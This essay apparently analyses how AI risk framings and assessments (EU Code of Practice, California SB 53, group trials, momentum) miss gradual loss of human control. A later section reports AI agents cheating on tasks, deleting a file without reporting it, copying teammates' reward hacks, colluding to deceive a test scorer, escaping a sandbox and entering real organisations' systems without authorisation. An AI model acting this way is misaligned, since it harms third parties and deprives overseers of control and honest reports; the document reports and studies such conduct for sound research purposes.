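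The charge about excluded groups seems a little unfair to the bicycle study, which includes women and the anti-cyclists who threw stones. But both groups left evidence of their views. A woman wrote to a magazine, and the anti-cyclists' victims described the attacks. The method finds people who have already given the product some meaning. A job applicant cannot do that if she never learns that a program rejected her, and freelancers who went on writing their own letters may not have known that the button existed. *The Social Construction of Technology*, a later critique, adds that the method assumes groups are equal and all present during design. Taxi drivers were not present when engineers designed the robotaxi.

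*The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, a reply to Winner, rejects the charge of moral indifference. Constructivists say that whether a technology is efficient depends on what people want from it, but this doesn't commit them to thinking all technologies equally acceptable. It means that people can't choose between technologies for purely technical reasons and have to argue about their goals. For example, a hospital manager and a nurse could agree on every measurement of a scheduling program and still disagree about whether to keep it.

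Brey regards most of Winner's charges as complaints that the studies are too narrow, a fault researchers could correct by widening them. He wrote in 1997 that some had begun to do so by examining the consequences of technical choices. Feenberg has since developed a more political version of the theory. In *Critical Constructivism*, he combines studies of particular designs and the public controversies they provoke with a criticism of technological civilisation as a whole.

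#### Similar machines in different societies

Brey thinks only the criticism about deeper causes challenges the method itself. If local groups decide what a technology becomes, societies with very different groups should end up with different technologies, and often they don't. For much of the twentieth century, a bicycle in Shanghai looked a lot like one in Amsterdam. Robotaxis now carry passengers in both American and Chinese cities, under very different governments.

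A constructivist can reply that the later societies imported the bicycle after other people had settled the arguments about its design. This reply works fairly well for the bicycle, and each society also decided for itself who would ride and whether to build cycle lanes. It works less well for AI, because companies in rival countries have developed similar systems within a few years of each other. Competition between firms and states better explains why so many of them want AI, while constructivism better explains how they let people use it. This agrees with Allan Dafoe's view that constructivism fits small scales best.

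### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes suggested that the balance between choice and constraint also changes with time. He studied the growth of electric power and concluded that technological systems acquire momentum. Many people can influence a young system, but it becomes harder to redirect as it grows. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) describes electrification as a process of about 50 years across several countries, in which chance mattered and earlier steps limited later ones. Companies, government agencies, professional societies and colleges shaped the system and were then shaped by it, which Hughes says added to its momentum. For instance, a college that trained students to run one kind of power network gave them a reason to oppose another.

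Large systems also tend to keep expanding. The essay *Momentum* explains that big companies often buy their smaller suppliers and try to control their workers' unions to protect themselves from disruption. Electricity companies also had a technical reason to expand, because a network is more efficient if it covers a wide area where customers need power at different times of day.

A system with momentum can still be stopped. In 2000, Germany's government and the power companies agreed to phase out nuclear energy, and the last reactors closed in 2023. Deciding not to build the first reactors would have been far quicker and cheaper. But while a system is still easy to change, as Freelancer.com's button was before its launch, people can know little about its effects.

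In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) advised people who want to direct technological change to master social, political and economic factors as well as technical ones. His theory partly reconciles determinism and constructivism, because determinists tend to cite mature systems and constructivists tend to study young ones. It doesn't fully explain why a system starts to grow, and a full explanation must still include investors who want a profit or governments that fear a rival.

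#### How much momentum AI had in late 2026

FreedomLab's *Technological momentum* divides momentum into mass and speed. Mass includes the number of businesses committed to a technology, the money they have invested, the infrastructure that supports it, and its standards and regulations. Speed is the pace of development. Nobody has a scale for measuring either in AI as a whole, and the parts of AI seem to differ a good deal in both.

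California could stop robotaxi rides on freeways without stranding many commuters, because Waymo offered them in only five areas and few people had organised their lives around them. The same order would be much harder to give in a city where half the households had sold their cars and relied on robotaxis. A restriction that takes a department six days in 2026 might then take years and a vote in the legislature.

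AI in offices had more mass, because some employers were already grading staff on their use of it. But no single model had become indispensable. Anthropic's customers went without Fable 5 for 19 days, and no city could go without electricity for that long. Chip factories and data centres probably had the most mass. Their owners need years of sales to recover the money they have spent, so they have a strong reason to oppose limits on demand. The rules were much less settled. In August the American government had a framework for the most advanced models but hadn't published it.

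By this rough estimate, it was already late to decide whether the industry should be large, but still early to decide where people may use AI, whom employers must consult and who pays when it fails. Rapid change makes the estimate less reliable. A government that takes three years to write a law about office AI may find that companies have already dismissed the staff who knew how to do the work without AI.

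### Risks that a decision could prevent

Constructivists are good at finding risks that somebody could have avoided by deciding differently. They ask who made each decision about AI, so they will notice if the same few companies keep appearing. That concern fits Pope Leo XIV's view that technology takes its character from the people behind it. They will also find that many features are optional. For example, a job site can label letters written with AI, and a hiring program can notify the applicants it rejects. If constructivists take Winner's criticism seriously, they will look for the people affected instead of waiting for them to complain.

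The approach is weaker on effects that nobody intended and no group represents. If AI makes stories better but more alike, as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, readers who would have enjoyed more variety have no association to speak for them. Gradual loss of control is similarly hard for the approach, because many of the people who might lose most are still children or not yet born. Constructivists can study such effects once someone complains, but fewer people may see a reason to if AI also changes what people want, as media ecologists fear.

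## What risk assessments built on the tool framing miss

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test a model before release and use the results to decide whether to sell it and with what safeguards. Europe and California have written rules around this practice. A gradual loss of control might involve only systems that do what their owners ask, so whether it could trigger one of these rules depends on what the rule counts as a risk.

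### Tests before release

A developer typically runs benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and asks a "red team" to try to make the model misbehave. Some tests check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. Several companies have published frameworks that commit them to extra measures, such as restricting access, if a model's abilities pass a stated threshold. Developers often report test results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model.

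Such tests can give some warning of a gradual loss of control. A benchmark of legal work can show whether a model drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer, and Bengio and colleagues think such results give some indication of which occupations AI is most likely to affect. But they add that the results may not predict changes in jobs or wages, which also depend on what thousands of law firms and their clients decide. No test of the model can show whether firms will stop training juniors, or who will be able to tell a good contract from a bad one 20 years later.

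Some companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This makes sense for a poison recipe that anyone can find in a library, but it works badly for a slow decline. If each of 20 successive models takes over 2% of the decisions that people still make, every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little. Together, the models will have taken over about a third of the decisions that people made at the start.

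### Europe's four named risks

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would concern only about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the Code must assess four risks from each model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The last covers only people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". During a gradual loss of control, people might still be able to shut down any particular model. A ministry would not want to, because its offices would stop working until it had installed another. According to a summary in Apollo Research's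 *All Governances Papers*, the term "loss of control" appears in the Code, in California's law and in some companies' system cards, although policymakers have no shared, usable understanding of what it means.

Signatories must also look beyond the four and list other risks that their model might pose, drawing on examples that include public mental health, democratic processes, economic security and concentration of power. A conscientious developer could add gradual loss of control as a risk to society as a whole. The Chapter treats a risk as more likely to be systemic if it is hard to reverse or can set off other risks, and gradual loss of control fits both descriptions.

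Even then, the developer would have trouble fitting the risk into the rest of the procedure. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but an employer could replace its clerks with a model a year out of date. Developers normally base their thresholds on what a model can do. For risks outside the named four, they may use other criteria if capability thresholds are unsuitable, but they would have to invent those criteria themselves. If they found the risk unacceptable, they would have to restrict or withdraw the model, but their customers could buy a similar one elsewhere.

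A developer may also skip independent outside testing if its model counts as "similarly safe" to one already accepted. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, introduce no materially different risk scenario, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This exemption is reasonable for help with biological weapons, but in a gradual loss of control, the tenth model of equal ability might matter more than the first because it could be the one cheap enough for every town council to buy.

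Gradual loss of control could therefore trigger the Code in principle, but a developer would have to voluntarily identify its own product as contributing to a decline that nobody yet knows how to measure. The EU's AI Office could make this more likely by publishing information on the risk, which signatories would then have to take into account. The Chapter also gives signatories ways to look for the risk after release, such as monitoring a model's effects and talking regularly with the people it affects.

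### California's "single incident"

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their assessments of that risk when they release a model, which they can do in a system card. The law defines a risk as catastrophic if developers could foresee that a model might play a significant part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying or damaging over $1 billion worth of property. The harm must all come from "a single incident".

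In that incident, the model must also do one of three things. It can give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It can act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it can evade the control of its developer or user. A model that did the work of a million clerks as instructed would do none of these, even if the clerks never found another job and their government lost interest in them.

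The wording was once broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gives the phrase as "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", with a minimum of 100 people instead of 50. A course of conduct could have included a fraud that lasted for months. By September, according to the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), legislators had narrowed the bill in several ways to address opponents' concerns, and only "a single incident" remained. But restoring the July phrase would not cover gradual loss of control, because that draft also required a dangerous capability, such as evading control or assisting in a cyberattack.

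The law's built-in review probably won't change this either. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The definition of catastrophic risk isn't on the list for review.

There are good reasons to define risk narrowly. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and a company can't meet that deadline for a gradual change that has no date. It is also reasonable for a safety rule to cover only some harms, as a fire code does. The narrow definition becomes a problem only if politicians treat a model that has passed its catastrophic-risk assessment as safe in general and no other official is responsible for monitoring slower harm.

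### Official reports with a wider view

Some official reports do cover slower harm. Bengio and colleagues devote a section to human autonomy, which they define as the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. This takes competence, because people can't govern their own actions if they no longer understand their choices. The section includes experiments in which users adopted an AI's opinions and errors, as well as emotional dependence. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users, which would be roughly a million people.

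The section also considers whether such effects could accumulate across the economy, politics and society until they pass a threshold and cause wider damage. This resembles gradual loss of control, though it starts from damage to individuals' autonomy. Bengio and colleagues call the possibility highly speculative and say researchers lack empirical methods to detect or measure these combined effects.

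Other international bodies have widened their scope. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026), a United Nations document, has a section on cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* includes monitoring of the whole AI ecosystem in its chapter on societal resilience. These reports may influence governments, but no company has to hold back a model because of them.

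Testing autonomy as well would not fix a problem with how researchers usually measure AI's effects on people. They give AI to some individuals and not others, which can produce the wrong answer about AI's effect on a group even if the researchers make no mistakes.

### An invented group of 100 people

Imagine a group of 100 people in which using AI gains the user 10 points of benefit, and each user costs every other person 0.15 points. The cost might arise because fluent applications make everyone else's applications less informative, or because fast colleagues raise the pace that a manager expects. A person's result is

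10u − 0.15k

where u is 1 for someone who uses AI and 0 for someone who doesn't, and k is the number of other people who use it. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the equivalent of the 0.15 for AI.

| Number of users | Result for each user | Result for each non-user | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 50 | 2.65 | −7.50 | −2.43 |
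| 99 | −4.70 | −14.85 | −4.80 |
| 100 | −4.85 | – | −4.85 |

Whatever the others do, a person gains 10 by adopting AI. Even the last holdout improves from −14.85 to −4.85 by adopting it. But once everyone has adopted it, each person loses 0.15 for each of the 99 other users and ends at 10 − 99 × 0.15 = −4.85, worse off than if AI had never arrived. Until 68 people use it, users can truthfully say that it has left them better off than before, so nobody would learn of the later losses from their testimonials.

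Now suppose researchers choose 50 of the 100 at random to use AI. The users average 2.65 and the others −7.50, an advantage of 10.15 for users, which would be the same with any other split. The extra 0.15 appears because each non-user is harmed by every user, while a user isn't harmed by her own use. If the researchers instead compare whole groups in which everybody adopts AI with whole groups in which nobody does, the effect is −4.85. Both results are correct, but an employee deciding whether to use AI needs the first, and an official deciding whether to encourage everybody to use it needs the second.

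Each user affects 99 others, so universal adoption is worse than none if each user causes each other person a loss above about 0.101, which is only about 1% of what the user gains. In a product test with a few dozen volunteers, a loss that small would probably be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between people.

If each user instead benefits every other person by 0.15, a trial within the group understates the gain from universal adoption. The trial shows an advantage of only 9.85, while universal adoption leaves everyone 24.85 better off. A trial can even show a loss when universal adoption would bring a gain. Suppose checking her code with AI takes a programmer 1 point of effort but makes shared software safer, which is worth 0.15 points to each of her 99 colleagues. The trial shows a loss of 1.15, although everyone would gain 13.85 if they all did it. An assessment that ignores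 spillovers can therefore also be too unfavourable to AI, and lead a government to neglect uses that deserve a subsidy.

### Why trials of social media may mislead

The same difficulty has complicated the dispute over whether social media harms teenagers' mental health. In many trials, researchers have paid or encouraged people to quit social media for a few weeks and found small improvements in their mental health. Skeptics conclude that social media can't explain much of the decline in American teenagers' mental health since 2012. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, replies that these trials measure what happens when one person quits and nearly all her friends keep using it.

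Felton distinguishes a local intervention, in which one person's social media use changes, from a global one, in which everybody's does. A girl who quits alone may still look at posts on her friends' phones, catch their anxiety or miss the parties they arrange online. News outlets may also have changed what they publish to suit social media, which affects her even if she never sees a feed. Felton compares her to someone who gives up smoking alone in a cramped building full of smokers, and whose lungs would benefit more if the neighbours stopped too.

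The trials are also short, typically one to three weeks, whereas teenagers use social media for years. Participants quit social media, and quitting may not undo a habit of comparing oneself with others that began at 13. Felton concludes only that small effects in such trials are weak evidence against social media having caused the decline, not that it did cause it. Hour-long chatbot experiments have similar limits, whether their results are alarming or reassuring.

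Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured the difference for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, using experiments in which college students' answers had real stakes. Economists usually value a product by what it is worth to a consumer while everyone else's use stays the same. By that standard, both platforms made the students better off. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who don't use a platform while others do, the estimated value became negative. Some active users preferred a world without the platform.

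The invented group shows how this can be rational. When everyone uses AI, a person who quit alone would fall from −4.85 to −14.85 points, so she would demand at least 10 points to quit. Yet she would sacrifice up to 4.85 points for nobody to have it. An analyst who knew only the 10-point figure would take it as proof that AI was valuable to her. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues describe people who feel compelled to use social media because they are in this kind of trap.

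Their study is good evidence that a popular product can make its own users worse off, but it doesn't show that AI does. Much of what people lose by leaving Instagram is contact with friends who still use it, and a person who stops using a chatbot doesn't lose that. AI may also benefit people who never use it, for instance by helping to develop medicines. AI is most like Instagram when people compete for the same thing, such as a job or a promotion, because one person's better application can lower another's chances.

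### Widening the assessment

Two proposals would have assessors look beyond the model, and one comes from the leading defenders of the tool framing. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining it alone, because safety depends largely on where and how people use it. They were writing mainly about misuse, and wanted companies to use red teams for early warning of what attackers might do, not to certify a model as safe.

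Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also applies to the invented group, where the same product leaves its user 10 points better off when only one person uses it, but leaves each user 4.85 points worse off when 100 people do. Nobody could tell which result to expect by inspecting the product. So a person can call AI a tool and still reject assessments that examine only the tool. But Narayanan and Kapoor mostly explain where not to look for safety, and an official who accepted their argument would still need something to measure.

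In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere divide evaluation into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects the wider society, economy and environment. For false information, an evaluator would first check how often the model makes false statements, then whether readers believe them, and finally whether people come to trust all news sources less. The researchers found that existing evaluations were concentrated in the first layer.

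Freelancer.com's letter-writing button would have done well in the first two layers, because its letters fitted the job posts and freelancers could use it without trouble. The harm to handwritten letters belongs to the third layer, which has the fewest evaluations. A developer also has little access to that layer, since employers react on someone else's website and may be responding to the combined effect of several companies' models.

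Pollution control offers a precedent for assessing both individual products and their combined effects. American regulators test car exhaust, but under the Clean Air Act of 1970 they also set limits on pollution in the air people breathe. Los Angeles can have smog even if every car there passes its test, because there are so many cars. Measurements of the air then give officials a reason to tighten the test or reduce traffic. For AI, there are many tests of individual systems but very few measurements of their combined effects.

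### Trials of whole groups

The most direct way to fill the third layer is to randomise whole groups, for example by giving AI to everyone in 20 offices and withholding it from everyone in 20 others. Felton suggests this kind of trial for both generative AI and social media. Such a trial would show spillovers that stay within an office, such as a faster expected pace of work.

Such trials need more participants than ordinary trials because people in one office resemble each other and share a manager. If m is the number of people in each group and r is the share of all variation that lies between groups, researchers need 1 + (m − 1)r times as many participants. With 100 people in each office and r at only 0.05, that is nearly six times as many, so the 4,000 people in these 40 offices would provide about as much information as 670 people chosen separately.

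Researchers can learn more by also varying the proportion of users. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this with help for unemployed graduates in France in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). In each of the areas served by 235 public employment agencies across ten regions, they offered the help to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible people, choosing the recipients at random. Some of the benefit came at the expense of job-seekers who received no help, particularly where jobs were scarce. A trial that randomized only individuals could not have found this. A study of AI-written applications could use the same design.

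Spillovers can spread beyond a group, however. An office without AI still receives its suppliers' AI-written emails and competes for customers with offices that have it. Some of its staff will use a chatbot on their phones. Felton also points out that institutions adapt only when a large part of a country changes its behaviour. No law school will rewrite its courses because 20 firms have joined a trial, yet those courses may determine how many people can judge a contract in 2046.

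Even a perfect measurement of spillovers may not show how AI affects society as a whole. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) warns that users' effects on one another need not match the outcomes for the whole system. Researchers could measure how AI affects every citizen's income and mood, add up the results, and still not know whether an election can change what the government does.

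### Places without AI

Communities that go without AI could serve as a comparison over a longer period, and as an anti-environment for everyone else. A study of television offers a model. In 1973 the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams and her colleagues learned that a Canadian town they called Notel, where a valley had blocked the signal, was about to get television for the first time. They tested its residents before television arrived and again two years later, along with residents of two similar towns that already had it. Children in Notel became more aggressive at play and lost their earlier lead over children in the other towns in thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects.

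This study was convincing because Notel lacked television due to its location in a valley, not by choice. A community that refuses AI today may be unusually religious, poor or suspicious of technology, and any of these could explain why it differs from its neighbours. Researchers would do better to study places where AI arrives late by accident, such as a school district whose contract is delayed. They would have to start before it arrives, as the Notel researchers did.

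Notel was also less isolated than it looks, since its residents watched television when they travelled and bought goods that companies advertised on it. Isolating a village from AI would be even harder. It could ban every chatbot and still depend on a bank that uses AI to decide on loans and a national government that raises its taxes from AI companies. Studying such a village could help researchers learn what AI does to people's skills and habits, but it couldn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens, because the villagers would live in the same state as everyone else.

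### Measuring human influence over decades

To answer that question, researchers would have to follow whole countries over time. Kulveit and colleagues call for work on estimating how far disempowerment has gone, and two figures from their account of the economy could be a starting point. In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the economy. If AI took over people's work, the share of income going to workers should fall. If AI systems and the companies that run them also became the main buyers, consumer spending should become a smaller share of the economy too.

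A statistical office could add the share of government revenue that comes from people's wages and spending, the share of official decisions that a person has the time and knowledge to reverse, and how long a hospital or tax office could operate with its AI switched off. It could test the last with a drill. Bengio and colleagues mention a smaller version, "reliance drills" that organisations run to find out whether employees depend too heavily on AI.

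If workers' share of income fell by one percentage point a year, each fall would look unremarkable beside the previous year's figure, but after 20 years the share would have dropped from 60% to 40%. By comparing every year with a fixed one, such as 2020, the office would avoid the error that developers make when they judge each model only by what it adds.

Economic growth is a poor measure of how much influence people keep. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. The share of income that goes to workers is also an imperfect measure. It can fall because landlords or oil companies earn more, and people who live on dividends or pensions may keep a good deal of influence. Voter turnout is easy to count, but it shows little about whether elected politicians still control anything. Officials might also learn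 to keep a figure steady while the influence it is meant to measure declines, for example by requiring a human signature on decisions that nobody reads.

Culture is even harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues judge institutions by how well they satisfy what people want. If AI also changes what people want, a survey could find satisfaction rising every year while people lost the ability to choose anything else. Researchers could check for this by asking the same people over decades what they value and what they would refuse to give up, then comparing their later answers with their early ones. The later researchers start, the more the early answers will already reflect life with AI.

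## What risk assessments built on the environment framing miss

An assessment built on the environment framing would examine a place or an institution, such as a school district or the market for web programmers, instead of a product. The assessors would look for spillovers and for how hard it is to stop using AI, and they would test users' judgement without it. A survey that asks the same people over decades what they value would also fit well. The assessors would need years of records, and they would seldom learn which company's model had caused what. Writers who see AI as an environment have mostly published warnings rather than assessments like this, and the warnings need some work before a researcher could test them.

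### Two warnings and what would count against them

*A Look at the Risks and Threats of Artificial Intelligence* (*Comunicar*, 2024) considers the dangers of AI from the perspective of media ecology. It uses eight scenarios from the Center for AI Safety, including new weapons, disinformation, AI that deceives people or seeks power, and "undermining", in which people delegate so much to machines that humanity may lose the ability to govern itself. Undermining closely resembles gradual loss of control. Most of the other scenarios describe actions by a particular person or system, so media ecology contributes little to the list.

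The article illustrates undermining with two Soviet officers. In 1962 Vasily Arkhipov voted against launching a nuclear torpedo from a submarine near Cuba, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. These cases show the value of a person who can say no, but they don't show whether officials who delegate everyday decisions lose the ability to take them back. Researchers could count how often officials overrule an AI and test how well they manage without it. If officials could still overrule the AI and manage without it after ten years of growing delegation, that would count against the scenario.

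The article proposes no such measurement. It borrows McLuhan's idea that people should "cool down" an overheated technology, and says that AI has not overheated yet. But it doesn't explain how a government would recognise overheating.

Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on climate change, *The End of Nature* (1989), is more concerned with meaning. In *A human environmentalism*, McKibben (2026) argues that people are defined by their limitations and their struggles against them, and that AI takes much of the meaning out of being human by removing those limitations. He deliberately chooses a trivial example, chatbots that imitate *New Yorker* cartoons and add real cartoonists' signatures. He objects to the plagiarism and the threat to cartoonists' jobs, but he is more troubled that something other than people is taking over work that people delighted in. "The point is the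 doing," he writes. In the version republished by Common Dreams, *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning*, he calls for a movement to make technology serve humanity or, failing that, to contain it.

Some of his worries are measurable, such as data centres' electricity use and their pollution of air and water. He also quotes a joint letter from prominent mathematicians, who say that years of training used to produce understanding and new questions as well as answers. The fear that this is being lost would be wrong if students who trained with AI asked better questions than earlier students did.

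McKibben's central claim is harder to test. In an earlier interview with Scientific American, he said that even if AI "works as it's supposed to", it will inevitably replace human beings as the measure of meaning. No finding about accidents or accuracy could count against that. Chess might be a counterexample, since computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s and millions of people still enjoy the game, though McKibben could say that it means less to them now. The climate campaign he co-founded, 350.org, is named after a safe level of carbon dioxide in the air, 350 parts per million, but his human environmentalism has no comparable number.

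### Models that cheat and models that rarely do

An assessment of "AI in offices" would average products that behave very differently. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026, measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the models all faced the same 25 scenarios, and that the testers repeated each variant five times. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report it.

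OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so even the developer is a poor predictor of a model's cheating rate. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, which is still far below the highest rates in the table.

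A model that rarely cheats may still be unsafe in other ways. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A hospital choosing an agent would want to know both its cheating rate and how well it resists injection. A study of how agents are changing hospitals wouldn't provide either, although replacing a bad model could be the quickest way to prevent harm.

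A media ecologist could reply that a model's surroundings matter as much as the model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and forbade them to cheat. One OpenAI model cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone, and in 94% when it worked in a team and had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record.

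These experiments are good evidence for the reply, but they also support the original charge. Claude Opus 5.5 saw cheats that had been accepted too, but it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. How the models rank may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. A buyer therefore needs to test specific models in a setting like her own.

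### What particular agents did in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests, and it later found a fourth incident. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that a British safety evaluation also found agents using both companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

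Long-term surveys of work and culture would miss events like these, which the agent framing describes well. Someone using that framing asks what the system was pursuing, what it had reason to know, whether it would do the same thing again, and what could have stopped it.

Anthropic's explanation changed when it looked into such questions. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. Someone using the tool framing might have repaired the setup and stopped there. But in a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now thought the models had tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. One model stopped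 when it realised that its target was real, though Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, while another continued despite considerable evidence. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misbehaviour this severe.

The assessment found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned task, whereas the best-known version of the agent framing predicts that an AI would seek power. Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces this version to two claims by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first is that an AI could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and the second is that almost any goal would give it a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In his example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone because people might turn it off and their bodies contain useful material. Anthropic's incidents are evidence that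 a model will take harmful steps towards an assigned goal, but not that it seeks power.

Agents misbehave outside tests as well. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. An automated classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 121 severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably post about their worst experiences. But if the ratings are even roughly right, an assessor who looked only at the typical effect would conclude that these agents are just a nuisance and miss the severe cases, which matter most.

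The media ecologist can point out that agents from competing companies went wrong in similar ways. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a set of British cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts. The companies may share training methods that reward success too narrowly, or face the same pressure to release models quickly. If so, correcting one model will not be enough. This is a good reason to study the industry as well as its products, but someone still had to find out which organisations' systems Claude had entered and tell them.

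### People who intend harm

The environment framing also reveals little about the particular people who deliberately misuse AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. The company could act because it knew who was using its model and for what. McLuhan thought that a medium has its effects whatever its content, so an analyst who followed him strictly would have no reason to distinguish fraudulent messages from legitimate ones.

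The *Comunicar* article does address misuse, including engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons and imitated voices. It proposes penalties, limits on access to powerful systems and support for defences against biological attack. These proposals are sensible, but none of them depends on McLuhan's ideas. Safeguards against misuse also vary between models. In Gray Swan's tests, attempts to get forbidden help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time with Gemini 4 Neon.

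A media ecologist could reply better by considering how misuse affects everyone else. Suppose criminals phone people and imitate their relatives' voices to ask for money. After enough of these frauds, a mother may hang up on her son when he really is stranded abroad. She has lost something even though nobody defrauded her, and arresting one gang won't restore her trust in the telephone. Only an assessment built on the environment framing would include that loss, but the police still have to catch the gang.

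### Who would have to act

The *Comunicar* article calls for governments, organisations, experts and "society at large" to oversee AI. With responsibility spread this widely, each can wait for the others to act. McKibben demands that technology "somehow be set in service to humanity" but does not specify who would do this. Constructivists already complain that the environment framing hides the decisions behind AI. Its vagueness about who should act can also give people an excuse not to make new decisions.

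This charge is only partly fair to the *Comunicar* article, which also calls for developers to certify that their systems pose minimal risk and to answer for errors. A movement can also make specific demands, as climate campaigners did when they asked universities to sell their shares in oil companies. But neither author connects such duties to the slow changes that make AI an environment.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on how the law could make AI agents interruptible, comes closer to doing so. Borrowing from climate law, it assumes that some attempts to stop an AI will fail and sets out who should prepare for the consequences. Where an agent controls physical equipment, the provider would have to fit a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep essential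 services going during an interruption. The supervising authority would need its own plan for acting without the systems it might order people to switch off.

These duties address a shared condition, since hospitals would owe them even if no particular AI had failed. Hospital managers can also use them to decide what to do next month. The media ecologist can therefore answer the criticism, but only by naming people and giving them tasks, as a lawyer would. It is harder to see who could have a duty to preserve the meaning of drawing cartoons.

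### Counting every change as a loss

McKibben complains that his email program keeps offering to write his letters. He refuses because "more is not the point". That is a reasonable choice for a professional writer, but a man who has struggled to write since a stroke may care more about reaching his daughter than about composing every sentence. If the program helps him write to her for the first time in years, an assessment that recorded only the decline in unaided writing would wrongly count his case as a harm.

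The environment framing encourages assessors to give more weight to what is lost than to what replaces it, because it starts from what existed before, and people usually know more about what they are losing. An assessor comparing a town before and after AI would have records of its newspapers, apprenticeships and clubs, but none for an activity that nobody had invented yet. It is also easy to describe the loss of an old skill, such as saddling a horse, as harm even if people no longer need it.

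The media ecologist can reply with Postman's own view that every new technology helps some people and harms others. The *Comunicar* article similarly says that McLuhan's approach requires attention to both good and bad effects. Assessors could follow this advice by deciding in advance what would count as a gain and asking the people affected, including the man who had the stroke. McKibben might object that people who have grown used to AI are poor judges of what they have lost. That may be true, but he would need evidence, such as people who gave up AI for a year and were glad they did.

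### When people depend on a system that fails

Dependence on an AI system changes how much damage its failure does. Officials therefore cannot have one team test AI systems and another study their surroundings, then simply add the two results together.

Suppose that a hospital's AI scheduling system fails once a year. The staff remember the old paper procedure, so they lose only one day's work. The supplier then releases a version that fails once every five years. Because failures are now so rare, the staff forget the paper procedure, and they lose ten days' work when the system next fails. The hospital's average loss has risen from one day a year to two, although the system fails only a fifth as often. A team testing the product would report a great improvement, while a team studying the staff would find a lost skill but wouldn't know how often anyone would need it. The expected loss is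 the failure rate multiplied by the recovery time, so a risk assessment has to measure both.

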